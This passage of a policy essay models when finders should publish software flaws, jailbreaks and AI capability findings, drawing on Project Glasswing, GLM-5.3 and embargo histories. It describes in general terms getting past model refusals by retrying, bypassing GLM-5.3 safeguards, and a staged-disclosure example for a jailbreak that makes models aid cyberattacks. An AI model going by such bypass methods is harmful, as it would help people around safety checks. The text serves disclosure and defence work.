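Lawfare drew a similar conclusion about the US government's process for deciding whether to reveal the flaws it holds. If rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to reveal them. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) modelled vendors, users and a hacker, and reached the related result that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can look for new flaws with little effort. When searching is that easy, attackers will probably find the flaw anyway, so K is high.

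Rediscovery alone therefore never justified a 90-day deadline, but pressure on vendors can. Suppose a finder reports 100 flaws. Without a deadline, the vendors patch them all on day 180. With a 90-day deadline, they patch 95 by day 90, and the finder publishes the other five, which stay unpatched for another 30 days. At RAND's yearly rate, about 2% of attackers would have each flaw between day 90 and day 180, so patching 95 flaws 90 days sooner prevents 171 days' worth of full-scale harm (95 × 90 × 0.02). If w = 0.7, publishing the other five causes 45 days' worth (5 × 30 × 0.3). Since 9 of those would have happened anyway, the deadline adds 36 days' worth of harm and prevents nearly five times as much.

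In this example, the deadline does more harm than good if fewer than about 0.5% of attackers know about each flaw. Some rediscovery is necessary because users gain nothing from an earlier patch for a flaw that no attacker would ever find. A 2% share is enough to justify the deadline, far less than the 30% that would justify publishing to warn users.

### After the fix

Exposure falls as users install the fix, and eventually silence does more harm than it prevents on the last few unpatched systems. Suppose that almost no attackers know about the flaw (K near 0), a warning would avert 30% of the harm, and a day of silence does a tenth of the harm attackers could do in a day at full exposure (c/a = 0.1). Under the rule, the flaw should then be published once exposure falls to 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. If users patch half of the remaining systems every 15 days, exposure reaches that level about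 42 days after the fix is released.

A half-life of fifteen days is optimistic for many products. Lbath and colleagues cite measurements of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in which silent updates took 27 days to reach half of them and manual updates took 41. With those half-lives, the wait would be 76 days for silent updates and 115 for manual ones. A browser with a half-life of five days would need only two weeks.

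The assumption that K is near zero is also doubtful, because attackers can study the patch. If half of them can work out the flaw from it, the finder should publish once exposure falls to 50%, which takes 15 days instead of 42. If 70% of them can, the finder has no reason to wait. But attackers may not yet do this as often as they could. Lbath and colleagues found that in 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after a flaw's official record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

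The rule can also be used in reverse to find what a policy assumes. A 30-day wait after the fix is right if about 39% of attackers can already work from the patch, given the 18.5-day half-life estimated from Verizon's data and the same values for w and c/a. That share seems plausible for widely used software, but nobody has measured it.

### Jailbreaks

For a jailbreak of a hosted model, w is close to zero before the fix, because users can do nothing with a warning. K may be close to zero too, so the finder should stay silent. When the developer blocks the jailbreak for everyone, E drops to zero at once, and any downside to silence is then enough to justify publishing. The delay is the time the developer takes to block the method, plus a few days to check that close variants fail too. At the speed of the Fable 5 repair, that would be about three weeks.

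A block doesn't have to be perfect before the finder can publish. If w and K are zero and c/a = 0.1, the finder can publish once the jailbreak works on less than a tenth of what it used to. Anthropic's classifier, which stopped more than 99% of attempts, would easily have met that threshold.

If the developer ignores the report, E stays at 1. With the same values and a 60-day half-time for K, the finder would have to wait 199 days for K to reach 0.9. The rule rewards the developer for doing nothing because it leaves out the developer's reaction. A finder dealing with a silent developer should follow Arora, Telang and Xu's reasoning and set a deadline that the developer has reason to meet.

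Some attacks work on open-weight models as well as hosted ones. Suppose hosted models account for 60% of the harm an attack could do, and downloaded copies for the other 40%. Once every host has blocked the attack, E falls to 0.4 and stays there. With w = 0 and c/a = 0.1, the finder should wait until K reaches 0.75, which takes 120 days if half of the attackers who still lack the method get it every 60 days. If the attack worked only on hosted models, the wait would end as soon as every host had blocked it.

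The 120-day delay makes sense only if attackers need the method, and on many open-weight models they don't. AISI, for example, got around DeepSeek-V4-Pro's occasional refusals by retrying a few times. In such cases K is effectively above 0.75 for the downloaded copies from the start, and the finder can publish as soon as the hosted models are safe.

### A capability finding with a five-month lag

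For a capability finding, K may jump instead of rising steadily. Suppose one lab knows how to make its model build exploits, and open-weight models can do the same five months later without the lab's method. K stays near zero for five months and then jumps to, say, 0.8. If c = 0, the lab should hold the method for five months whether a warning would avert 30% of the harm or 70%, because K passes both thresholds on the same day. The lab should therefore focus on estimating how long open-weight models will take to catch up.

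The hold is useful only if defenders do something with the five months. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders put protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model and before the public release:

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders finish the work, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the hold. If each side needs five months on average, a five-month hold has a 43% chance of success. Doubling the hold raises the chance only to 49%, because attackers keep looking for a substitute during the hold. If defenders worked twice as fast, a five-month hold would have a 63% chance. Commey also describes a nearly empty window, in which defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year hold then succeeds 11% of the time, and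 an endless one would do hardly any better.

The formula assumes that attackers are equally likely to find a substitute at any time. A predictable open-weight release would give defenders somewhat better odds, but they would still gain more by working faster than by asking for a longer hold.

Who gets access during the hold also matters. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. A well-funded attacker may be able to steal a model, copy one through its paid interface or buy access through an intermediary, while a small hospital can do none of these. If attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, the restriction delays the defenders more.

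Landolt and colleagues tried to calculate the best length for such a hold. In their analysis, a lab decides how many weeks to give a new AI model to defenders alone while defenders and attackers race to patch or exploit flaws. Releasing the model to both sides at once gave defenders no head start, and neither did withholding it from both. For Mythos Preview, the best hold was 12 weeks with one flaw at stake and 24 weeks with two. The best hold was longer when the jump in capability was larger.

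In that calculation, attackers stay a generation behind until the lab releases its model, because they have no other source. But Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. A 168-day window starting with the announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7 would have lasted until September 22. For more than three weeks of that window, attackers could have nearly matched the withheld model's ability to build exploits by downloading GLM-5.3. The calculation gives good reason to give defenders access first, but the measured lag is a better guide to how long they have.

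### If the harm grows as models improve

So far a has been constant, but a finding may become more harmful as attackers apply it with better models. If c = 0, this doesn't change the best date, because a has dropped out of the rule. If silence does harm (c > 0), that harm matters less by comparison when a is larger, so the finder should wait longer.

How much longer the wait gets depends on what else is changing. Suppose a doubles every 5.7 months, as the length of models' cyber tasks has. For a patched flaw with a 15-day half-life, the wait rises only from 42 days to 46, because exposure falls much faster than the harm grows. For the attack that still works on downloaded copies, exposure has stopped falling, and the wait rises from 120 days to about six months. If half of attackers needed more than 5.7 months to get that method, the threshold would rise faster than K, and the finder should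 never publish it.

That result depends on w being zero. If a warning averts some of the harm, K eventually passes 1 − w no matter how large a becomes. The rule also assumes that a warning helps equally whenever it comes. If it would help most while models are still weak, the finder has a case for publishing early that the rule doesn't capture. The finder should then be able to name the defenders and say what they would do with the time.

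### What makes a delay defensible

Most finders will never fill in all five symbols, but they can still explain a delay well enough for somebody else to judge it. The explanation should begin by naming a purpose, such as "to let the vendor write a patch" or "to let browser users install the update". "To be responsible" doesn't qualify, because nobody could tell when the finder had achieved it.

Someone must also be able to act during the delay. Lbath and colleagues compiled figures showing how often reported flaws go unfixed. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 165 of 3,216 reports that Anthropic sent them directly (5%), and 464 of 1,871 that a security firm had reviewed first (25%). By October, vendors had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws reported by Google's Big Sleep (94%). The programs differ in their targets and in the age and severity of the flaws, so the way of reporting doesn't explain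 the whole gap. But when a maintainer has hundreds of unread reports, another month's delay may achieve nothing, and the finder would do better to offer a tested patch or find someone else who can write one.

The length of a delay should be based on a measured rate, such as how fast users install updates, how often others report the same flaw or how far open-weight models lag behind. Anthropic has not published a rediscovery rate to support its new 30-day deadline. If c = 0 and a warning averts half of the harm, rediscovery alone would justify 30 days only for a flaw that half of attackers would have within a month. Some flaws found by AI may spread that fast. Anthropic could also argue that the deadline puts pressure on vendors. That argument requires much less rediscovery, but Anthropic would need to show that maintainers can respond in 30 days.

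The finder should set an end date at the start, since otherwise anyone who benefits from silence can keep asking for more time. A hold that lasts until an event, such as a patch or an open-weight release, also needs an end date in case the event never happens.

Finally, a delay needs conditions for ending early, because its length is only an estimate. In the model, each condition is a sudden change in K or E. An attack using the flaw, a public post by someone else or a second independent report suggests that K is higher than the finder thought. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. A finder who had said in advance what a second report would mean for the release date could have asked for an earlier one when that report arrived.

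### Unknown inputs, rare disasters and self-interest

One objection to calculating a release delay is that nobody knows the inputs. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), a collection of moral dilemmas for security researchers, includes one in which the researchers can't predict when attackers will find a flaw, or whether they ever will. They know only that finding it will take at least nine months and that a working attack will take at least a year, which is more than real finders usually know.

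More elaborate models have the same problem. Landolt and colleagues could not get the costs of delay from public data, so they tried a range of values. To estimate what each AI model can do, they had a language model play five security experts. When they varied those estimates, the window for one flaw mostly stayed between 9 and 15 weeks. But this range reflects how much the simulated experts disagreed, and they could all be wrong in the same direction. Commey compared four release policies under thousands of combinations of assumptions. Keeping a model under the developer's control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges of assumptions and 32.3% with wide ones, so Commey doesn't treat these shares as probabilities.

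But a finder has to choose a date even without good inputs, and choosing 90 days because everyone does also relies on guesses about K and w. Rough limits are sometimes enough. The researchers in the dilemma know that K will be zero for nine months, so waiting six months for a vendor that is making progress causes no attacks on users. If plausible inputs give delays anywhere from 30 to 300 days, the finder at least learns which input to investigate first.

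The rule compares ordinary daily harm, so it is harder to apply when publishing a finding carries a small chance of an irreversible disaster. Suppose publishing on the best date would save $10 million compared with permanent silence, but also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $20 million, so the finder should never publish. If the chance is 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is $4 million and publishing is worthwhile, but nobody can tell those two probabilities apart. Commey's model has the same limitation, since the analyst has to supply the cost of a catastrophe. When the answer depends on a number this uncertain, the finder should remember that publication can be postponed but not undone. That is a good reason to set no release date for the details of a biological weapon.

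The people choosing the inputs also have something to gain. A researcher with a conference talk in two weeks may decide that silence does great harm. In the example of the patched flaw, doubling c cuts the wait from 42 days to 27, and nobody outside could easily show that the higher figure was wrong. The vendor would prefer to set c at zero, and the finder would then never publish under the rule as long as K stayed near zero. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab weighing its own losses from delay may choose a shorter window than would be best for society, and Commey notes that a private lab counts only part of the harm its release causes.

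A standing policy helps because the finder sets the length of the delay before knowing which flaw it will apply to or who will benefit. If a finding doesn't fit the policy, someone with no stake in the publication could choose w and c. The finder can then publish those values with the details of the flaw, so that anyone who disagrees with the length of the delay can redo the calculation.

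## What past holds achieved, and how embargoes break

Several organizations have held back a model or a finding for long enough that outsiders can see the results. Useful questions about each hold are what it was for, how long it lasted, what people did in the meantime, and when attackers could get the same capability or finding anyway. Project Glasswing has the best records, because Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found and the flaws that maintainers have fixed.

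### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced Glasswing on April 7 with founding partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The partners could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public, to secure critical software before attackers had a similar model. In a May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it would release models of this class once it had much stronger safeguards, but gave no date. About 50 organizations had access at first, and Anthropic announced roughly 150 more on June 2 in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

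A week later the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. The hold on the unguarded capability lost much of its value in late August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote of the rivals Anthropic had expected, "Those models have now arrived." The first partners therefore had a head start of about 20 weeks, and the organizations that joined in June had about 12.

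After one month, most of the partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

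In its May update, Anthropic did not say how many of those 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. It explained that describing the partners' findings in detail would put users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of unpatched flaws, but attackers would have learned almost nothing from the number fixed, and that number would best show whether the hold worked.

For open-source software the record is much better. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

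| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that one of six outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real flaws, including known ones and ones maintainers won't fix |
| Reported | 5,087 | 1,862 sent after a firm's review and 3,225 sent directly, which may include false alarms |
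| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that a maintainer answered |
| Patched | 629 | Flaws that maintainers fixed after the report |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Those 629 fixes were for flaws of any severity that any Claude model had found in open-source projects over a full year, while the partners' 10,000 were serious flaws they had found in their own software by late May, so the two figures aren't comparable. The 5,087 flaws are only those reported to maintainers. News reports sometimes give that figure as the number the models found, but most of the candidates haven't been checked yet.

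Even within open source, the share of flaws fixed depends on which reports are counted. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the totals for May 22, when maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%), including 75 of the 530 rated high or critical severity (14%). The total number of reports was lower in November than in October because Anthropic had found that many were duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Removing duplicates raises the percentage fixed even if maintainers fix no more flaws.

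A patched flaw may still be exploitable on most users' machines, so the count of 629 patched flaws overstates how many attackers can no longer exploit. The count may also miss some fixes, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic then has to notice the change itself.

If reports and fixes both arrived at a steady pace between the May and November totals, maintainers had fixed about 415 of 3,700 reported flaws, or 11%, when GLM-5.3 came out in late August. The true number of fixes is probably between 97 and 629. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unfixed when attackers got a model capable of exploiting them.

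Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes in May: most reports were still early in their 90-day window, some fixes were missing from the count, and maintainers were overloaded. By November, some serious reports were past their deadline, so the first reason had become much weaker, but the third had not. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can't include flaws that were still unpatched.

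Anthropic and the outside firms were short of people too. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after review. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic also acknowledged that it lacked the capacity to report many real flaws. Companies using Claude Security, a tool built on a model already on sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic's explanation is that the companies were fixing their own code, whereas volunteers had to work through a disclosure process.

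Glasswing therefore seems to have worked well for organizations like Mozilla, which could assign staff to the repairs, and much less well for volunteer projects. It was still better than releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April without safeguards, because maintainers would then have had the same backlog while attackers searched the same code. Anthropic could not have gained more time by extending the hold, because Z.ai's release would have ended the head start anyway. More people to check reports and write patches would have helped more.

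### Shorter and older holds

| Hold | Stated purpose | Length | What people did meanwhile | When others could get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Prevent misuse | Almost 9 months | Studied misuse and ways to detect the model's text | After 6 months, from a replica |
| Botulinum toxin sequence, 2013 | Wait for a treatment that worked | Over a year | Tested existing antitoxins | When the sequence was published |
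| GLM-5.3's weights, 2026 | Test and strengthen safeguards | 2 weeks | Selected partners tried the model | On release |
| Some Google DeepMind papers, reported in 2025 | Protect a competitive lead | 6 months | Nothing that depended on the delay | Varies by paper |

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full one to write fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model the size of the full GPT-2, which they estimated took about $50,000 of computing to train. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

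The hold probably doesn't explain that result. If GPT-2 had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, the replica should have caused some visible trouble in the three months before the official release. More likely, the full model was not very useful for abuse. Releasing it in stages was still sensible given what OpenAI knew in February, because each release let OpenAI look for misuse before deciding on the next.

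The botulinum case is the clearest example of a hold with a purpose that somebody could check. In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported a botulinum toxin that appeared to be a new type, and feared that existing antitoxins would not work against it. They published their findings but withheld the gene sequence, which might have helped someone make the toxin, until there was a treatment. Federal scientists later showed that an antitoxin already in use neutralized it, and the sequence is now public. The hazard fell because a defense existed, which is much better than a hazard that falls because attackers have caught up. (It also turned out that the toxin had been less of a threat than it first seemed, and withholding the sequence made that harder for other laboratories to check.)

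Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a fixed two weeks and, Axios reports, gave selected security partners access in controlled environments during that time. An AI governance researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organizations to register before using their most capable models for security work and have set no date for dropping that rule.

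Two weeks was too short for the defensive work that Z.ai had begun. Its model and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, but around the time of the announcement Z.ai had disclosed only 53 and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo (news.baeke.info, 2026). If serious flaws take about two weeks to patch even when maintainers get to them, few users could have installed fixes for the embargoed flaws before the weights came out. Anyone could then run the same model on the same code. Anthropic later got past the safeguards with simple techniques, so they hadn't improved enough to make up for this.

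The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers described the aim as protecting the lab's lead over competitors. A company is entitled to keep trade secrets, but a delay for that purpose doesn't protect the people an attack might hurt. It therefore shouldn't count as evidence that safety holds are normal or that six months is a reasonable length for one. A lab that delays a paper for both safety and competitive reasons should say how much of the delay is due to each.

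### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Encryption depends on math problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. Two older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. Because a large quantum computer could break both, governments had already approved "post-quantum" replacements that depend on different problems.

While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the math behind some widely used encryption. The companies said in a joint statement on December 5 that the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They had told the US government promptly and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

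VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The labs and the government had been talking privately since the summer. According to a New York Times story summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA eventually asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

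Accounts differ on whether the labs agreed. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had paused. According to Reuters' sources, as reported in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and Google had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI had reportedly paused too. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

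On December 2 the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography for national security systems, and eight technology companies urged everyone else to move quickly too. The government and the labs had published a warning but kept the method secret. That makes sense when the remedy is known but takes a long time to install. Organizations can replace their encryption without knowing how the attack works, but even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have shortened their original multi-year schedules, don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027.

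Delaying the warning was more harmful than it would be for most software flaws. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once an attack becomes practical, so a bank that changes its encryption in 2028 does not protect messages that somebody copied in 2026. The companies have withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders can't work out how long the public went without a warning.

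Anthropic handles this better for software flaws. It posts a hash of each finding on its dashboard. The hash is a short code calculated from the finding's details, but it doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that it matches. If the labs had posted hashes of the cryptographic findings in the summer, outsiders could eventually check how long the labs had waited, and an attacker would have learned very little.

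Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the secrecy but opposes the pause. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, but that it is different from slowing discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. She also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few labs, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her an interest in continued research, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

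Two labs found weaknesses separately, which is good evidence for her point about containment but weaker evidence that a pause achieves nothing. If the leading American labs are several months ahead, stopping could delay an attack by some of those months. VandeHei also reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and a pause would keep the labs from producing more results that could be stolen.

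Whether a pause would help depends on which systems the researchers would be studying. Defenders already know they need to replace RSA and elliptic curves, so a better attack on those would mostly help attackers, although it might also persuade organizations that are putting off the work to start. For the post-quantum replacements, it is far better to find a weakness now than after the whole internet has moved to them. On November 30 Anthropic published an attack on some of the math behind those replacements. Goldwasser says the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use. A pause that also covered this research would leave everyone relying on less thoroughly tested encryption.

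Faisal also cites a Reuters report that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users can do and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Because the NSA also breaks foreign codes, a first look could tempt it to delay a warning. But in this case, it issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

The secret held for months, but it came out amid confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumors that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous problem with implications for encryption. Anthropic's separate post-quantum result and an urgent NSA warning followed, on the same day as another official statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

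On the day of the warning, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who could not share all he knew, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). He told organizations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. That was useful advice, but it also showed rival researchers which math to study. Even before the warning, he had told a reporter that AI was on course to break some of the math protecting the internet (Nolan, 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*). The method itself did not leak. The joint statement setting out what the weaknesses did and did not affect came three days after the warning, though the companies could have had it ready on the first day.

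### How embargoes break

Embargoes on software flaws usually fail in more ordinary ways. Meltdown and Spectre, the processor flaws that Google found in 2017, let a program read data it should not be able to see. Chip makers, cloud companies and operating system developers had to prepare fixes, and they agreed to publish on January 9, 2018.

The Linux fix for Meltdown had to go into public code. Outsiders saw developers rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, and wondered why. On December 26 an engineer at the chip maker AMD wrote in a public message that AMD's processors didn't need the change, and mentioned the kind of memory access that Meltdown exploits. The Register ran a story on January 2. By January 3 a researcher in Amsterdam had an attack working, and that afternoon Google published the details, six days before the embargo was due to end.

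The secret lasted about seven months despite the number of companies involved, which people often blame for the leak. It came out within weeks once the repair was visible and people had a reason to look at it. Adding companies probably still raised the risk, since each had its own repairs to make and its own engineers who might explain them in public.

The embargo also left out people who needed to know. Many smaller cloud companies and some operating system developers learned of the flaws only when the public did, and Intel had not told US cybersecurity officials before the news broke. Keeping the group small therefore disadvantages users of products whose makers the finder leaves out.

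KRACK, a flaw in how Wi-Fi devices set up encryption, shows the risk of one party patching early. Mathy Vanhoef, who found it, told the developers of the OpenBSD operating system in July 2017. They did not want to hold back a finished fix, so he let them release it quietly at the end of August, about when he then planned to publish. But CERT/CC had begun notifying many more vendors, and publication moved to October 16. For almost seven weeks, anyone could have studied OpenBSD's change and worked out a flaw that affected nearly every Wi-Fi device.

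Nobody is known to have done so. Vanhoef nevertheless called his decision a mistake, and said that OpenBSD would hear about future flaws closer to the end of an embargo. OpenBSD had his permission to release its fix early, so it broke no agreement. The mistake was to let the publication date slip by weeks after OpenBSD had released the fix. A finder who allows an early patch should treat the publication date as fixed from then on.

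An embargo can fail in a third way, without a leak, when somebody else finds the flaw. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag both let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. Copy Fail became public at the end of April 2026, along with a short working exploit. The Linux kernel's developers had already fixed it, but many of the distributions that people install had not shipped the fix, and attackers were using the flaw within days.

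Hyunwoo Kim found Dirty Frag, which resembled Copy Fail, and reported it privately to the kernel's developers. On May 7 he told the Linux distributions, which agreed to a five-day embargo. That same day, somebody outside the agreement published an exploit for part of Dirty Frag. Kim consulted the distributions and then published everything, although none of them had a patch ready for users.

Copy Fail had probably made this more likely. When a serious flaw becomes public, other people search the surrounding code for similar ones, and AI tools make that search quick. Someone else's publication can make a finder's estimate of how long a flaw will stay secret out of date overnight. Anyone holding a flaw similar to one in the news should, without waiting for a second report, ask the developers for an earlier disclosure date.

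### Keeping an embargo, and ending it early

The most reliable way to reduce leaks is to tell fewer people. Suppose, as an illustration, that each party has a 1% chance of leaking during the embargo, and that the chances are independent. The probability that an embargo with n parties holds is then

P = 0.99^n

This gives about 90% with 10 parties, 61% with 50 and 13% with 200. If the risk also grows with time, doubling the length of an embargo with 50 parties cuts the probability from 61% to 37%. Real leaks aren't independent, and some organizations are far more careful than others, but the calculation shows why a group can still be bad at keeping a secret even when each party is trustworthy.

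A finder should ask what each new party would do before the publication date and how many users that would protect. The people who have to write the fix need to know first, while those who only have to adapt or install it can be told a few days before publication, as the linux-distros list arranges and as Vanhoef decided to do for OpenBSD. A large cloud company may be worth telling early because it can protect millions of customers, but a company that only wants time to prepare a blog post is not.

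The fix needs the same secrecy as the report. If the developers can't keep it out of public code until they ship it, the finder should count the embargo from the day the fix becomes visible and keep the remaining embargo short.

The parties should also agree in writing, before anyone shares the details, on what will happen if the secret gets out. The plan should name who can end the embargo and how to reach them on a holiday, since Meltdown came out over New Year. It should list the events that end the embargo automatically, such as an attack or a public exploit. It should also include a draft warning with any workaround, so that nobody has to write one after attacks have begun. Kim could publish within hours because he and the distributions had already agreed on what would happen if a third party released an exploit.

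How much to release early depends on how much has leaked. When a working exploit is public, the vendor should publish the warning, the workaround and whatever patch it has, even if incomplete. When only a rumor is out, as with the cryptographic weaknesses, the parties can confirm that a problem exists, say which systems it affects and tell people what to do, while withholding the method. They should do this together, on the same day. If each answers the rumor separately, outsiders can compare the answers and learn more than any party meant to reveal.

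## What to publish when the hold ends

A finding is made up of several pieces of information, and the finder can publish each one on a different date.

### Releasing a finding in steps

| What the finder releases | What defenders gain | What other scientists gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a problem exists | Time to ask whether it affects them | Little they can use | A hint that searching may pay off |
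| How severe it is, and in which systems | A reason to act, and a place to start | A claim to compare with their own results | A choice of targets |
| Aggregate results, such as success rates | A way to compare products and track fixes | Numbers they can cite but not check | The name of the weakest product |
| The general method | A way to test their own systems and block similar attacks | Enough to attempt a replication | A starting point, if they are skilled |
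| The exact prompts, code or data | An exact test of the fix | A full replication | An attack they can copy |

Even early steps can help readers guess what is being withheld. When the NSA urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography on December 2, it didn't say which algorithms the AI labs had found weaknesses in. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) examined the list of algorithms the agency wanted organizations to look for in their systems and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because the alternatives the advisory still allowed had already appeared in the agency's earlier guidance.

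The notice gave attackers a good clue and left most users guessing if Valsorda is right, or led defenders to worry about the wrong thing if he is not. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complained that the public had to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs" because, as he understood it, the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet.

A warning that names the affected system is much easier to act on. On December 6 the Ethereum Foundation said that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, but that the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. It urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their funds (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Attackers could read the warning too, but users could remove the money attackers wanted. When users can't protect themselves in this way,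 the finder has less reason to name the system early.

Publishing a demonstration is usually more hazardous for a jailbreak than for a software flaw. Project Zero publishes demonstration code because it helps administrators decide which patches to install first and security experts detect attacks. The team argues that its code almost always needs substantial further work before anyone can attack with it. A jailbreak prompt may need no further work, because an attacker can paste it into a chat window.

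### A worked example

Suppose an evaluation team finds a technique that makes hosted models from three developers, A, B and C, help with cyberattacks. In 50 attempts on each model, it works 41 times on A's, 33 times on B's and 12 times on C's.

| Date | What happens | What becomes public | Why then |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | The team reports to all three developers and sets February 25 as the publication date | Two hashes, with no description | To show later what the team knew on this date |
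| January 18 | The team posts a short notice | That three unnamed developers have a report about a safeguard weakness, and the publication date | Other developers can ask whether it affects them |
| January 25 | An outside tester repeats the result under embargo | Nothing | Nobody can repeat it once the developers have blocked the technique |
| February 1 | A blocks the technique | Nothing | The details would still work on B's and C's models |
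| February 12 | B blocks the technique | Nothing | The details would still work on C's model |
| February 25 | The deadline arrives, and C has not replied | The kind of harm, its severity, the developers' names and the success rates before and after each fix | C's customers can add their own filters or switch models |
| March 8 | C blocks the technique | C's new success rate | It reveals nothing about the method |
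| March 15 | The team finishes testing variations | The general method, in a paper | The technique no longer works on any of the three models |
| March 15, 2028 | An outside reviewer looks at the exact prompts again | The prompts, or a new review date | Newer models may have made them harmless |

The deadline is 45 days because a motivated developer can block a jailbreak in about 18 days, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the other developers may need more time. The team waits only a week after C's fix because users of a hosted model have nothing to install.

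The team has to retest each model thoroughly before reporting a fix. If the technique still worked in 1% of attempts, 50 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time, so 50 failures in a row would be weak evidence of a fix. The chance of 300 attempts all failing would be only about 5%.

Naming C on February 25 while its model is still vulnerable alerts attackers that the model has a weakness. But they don't learn how to exploit it, and C comes under pressure to act. Holding back the method until C has fixed its model also fits Anthropic's policy for software flaws that affect many projects at once, which is meant to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public.

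The team also needs a final date in case C never acts. Without one, C could keep the method secret indefinitely by ignoring its email, even though A and B had fixed their models. The team could set April 26 for publishing the general method, unless an outside reviewer decides the harm would be too great.

### Committing to a finding with a hash

Like the hashes on Anthropic's dashboard, the two in the example let the team show later that it had the finding on January 11. The procedure is simple:

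1. The finder writes the finding in a file and adds a long random number.
2. The finder runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters.
3. The finder posts the code somewhere that records the date and doesn't allow later changes.
4. When the hold ends, the finder publishes the file, including the random number.
5. Readers run the file through the same function. If they get the same code, the finder had that exact text on the earlier date.

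Changing a single comma in the file would produce a completely different code. Without the random number, a rival who suspected what the finding was could hash likely descriptions until one matched.

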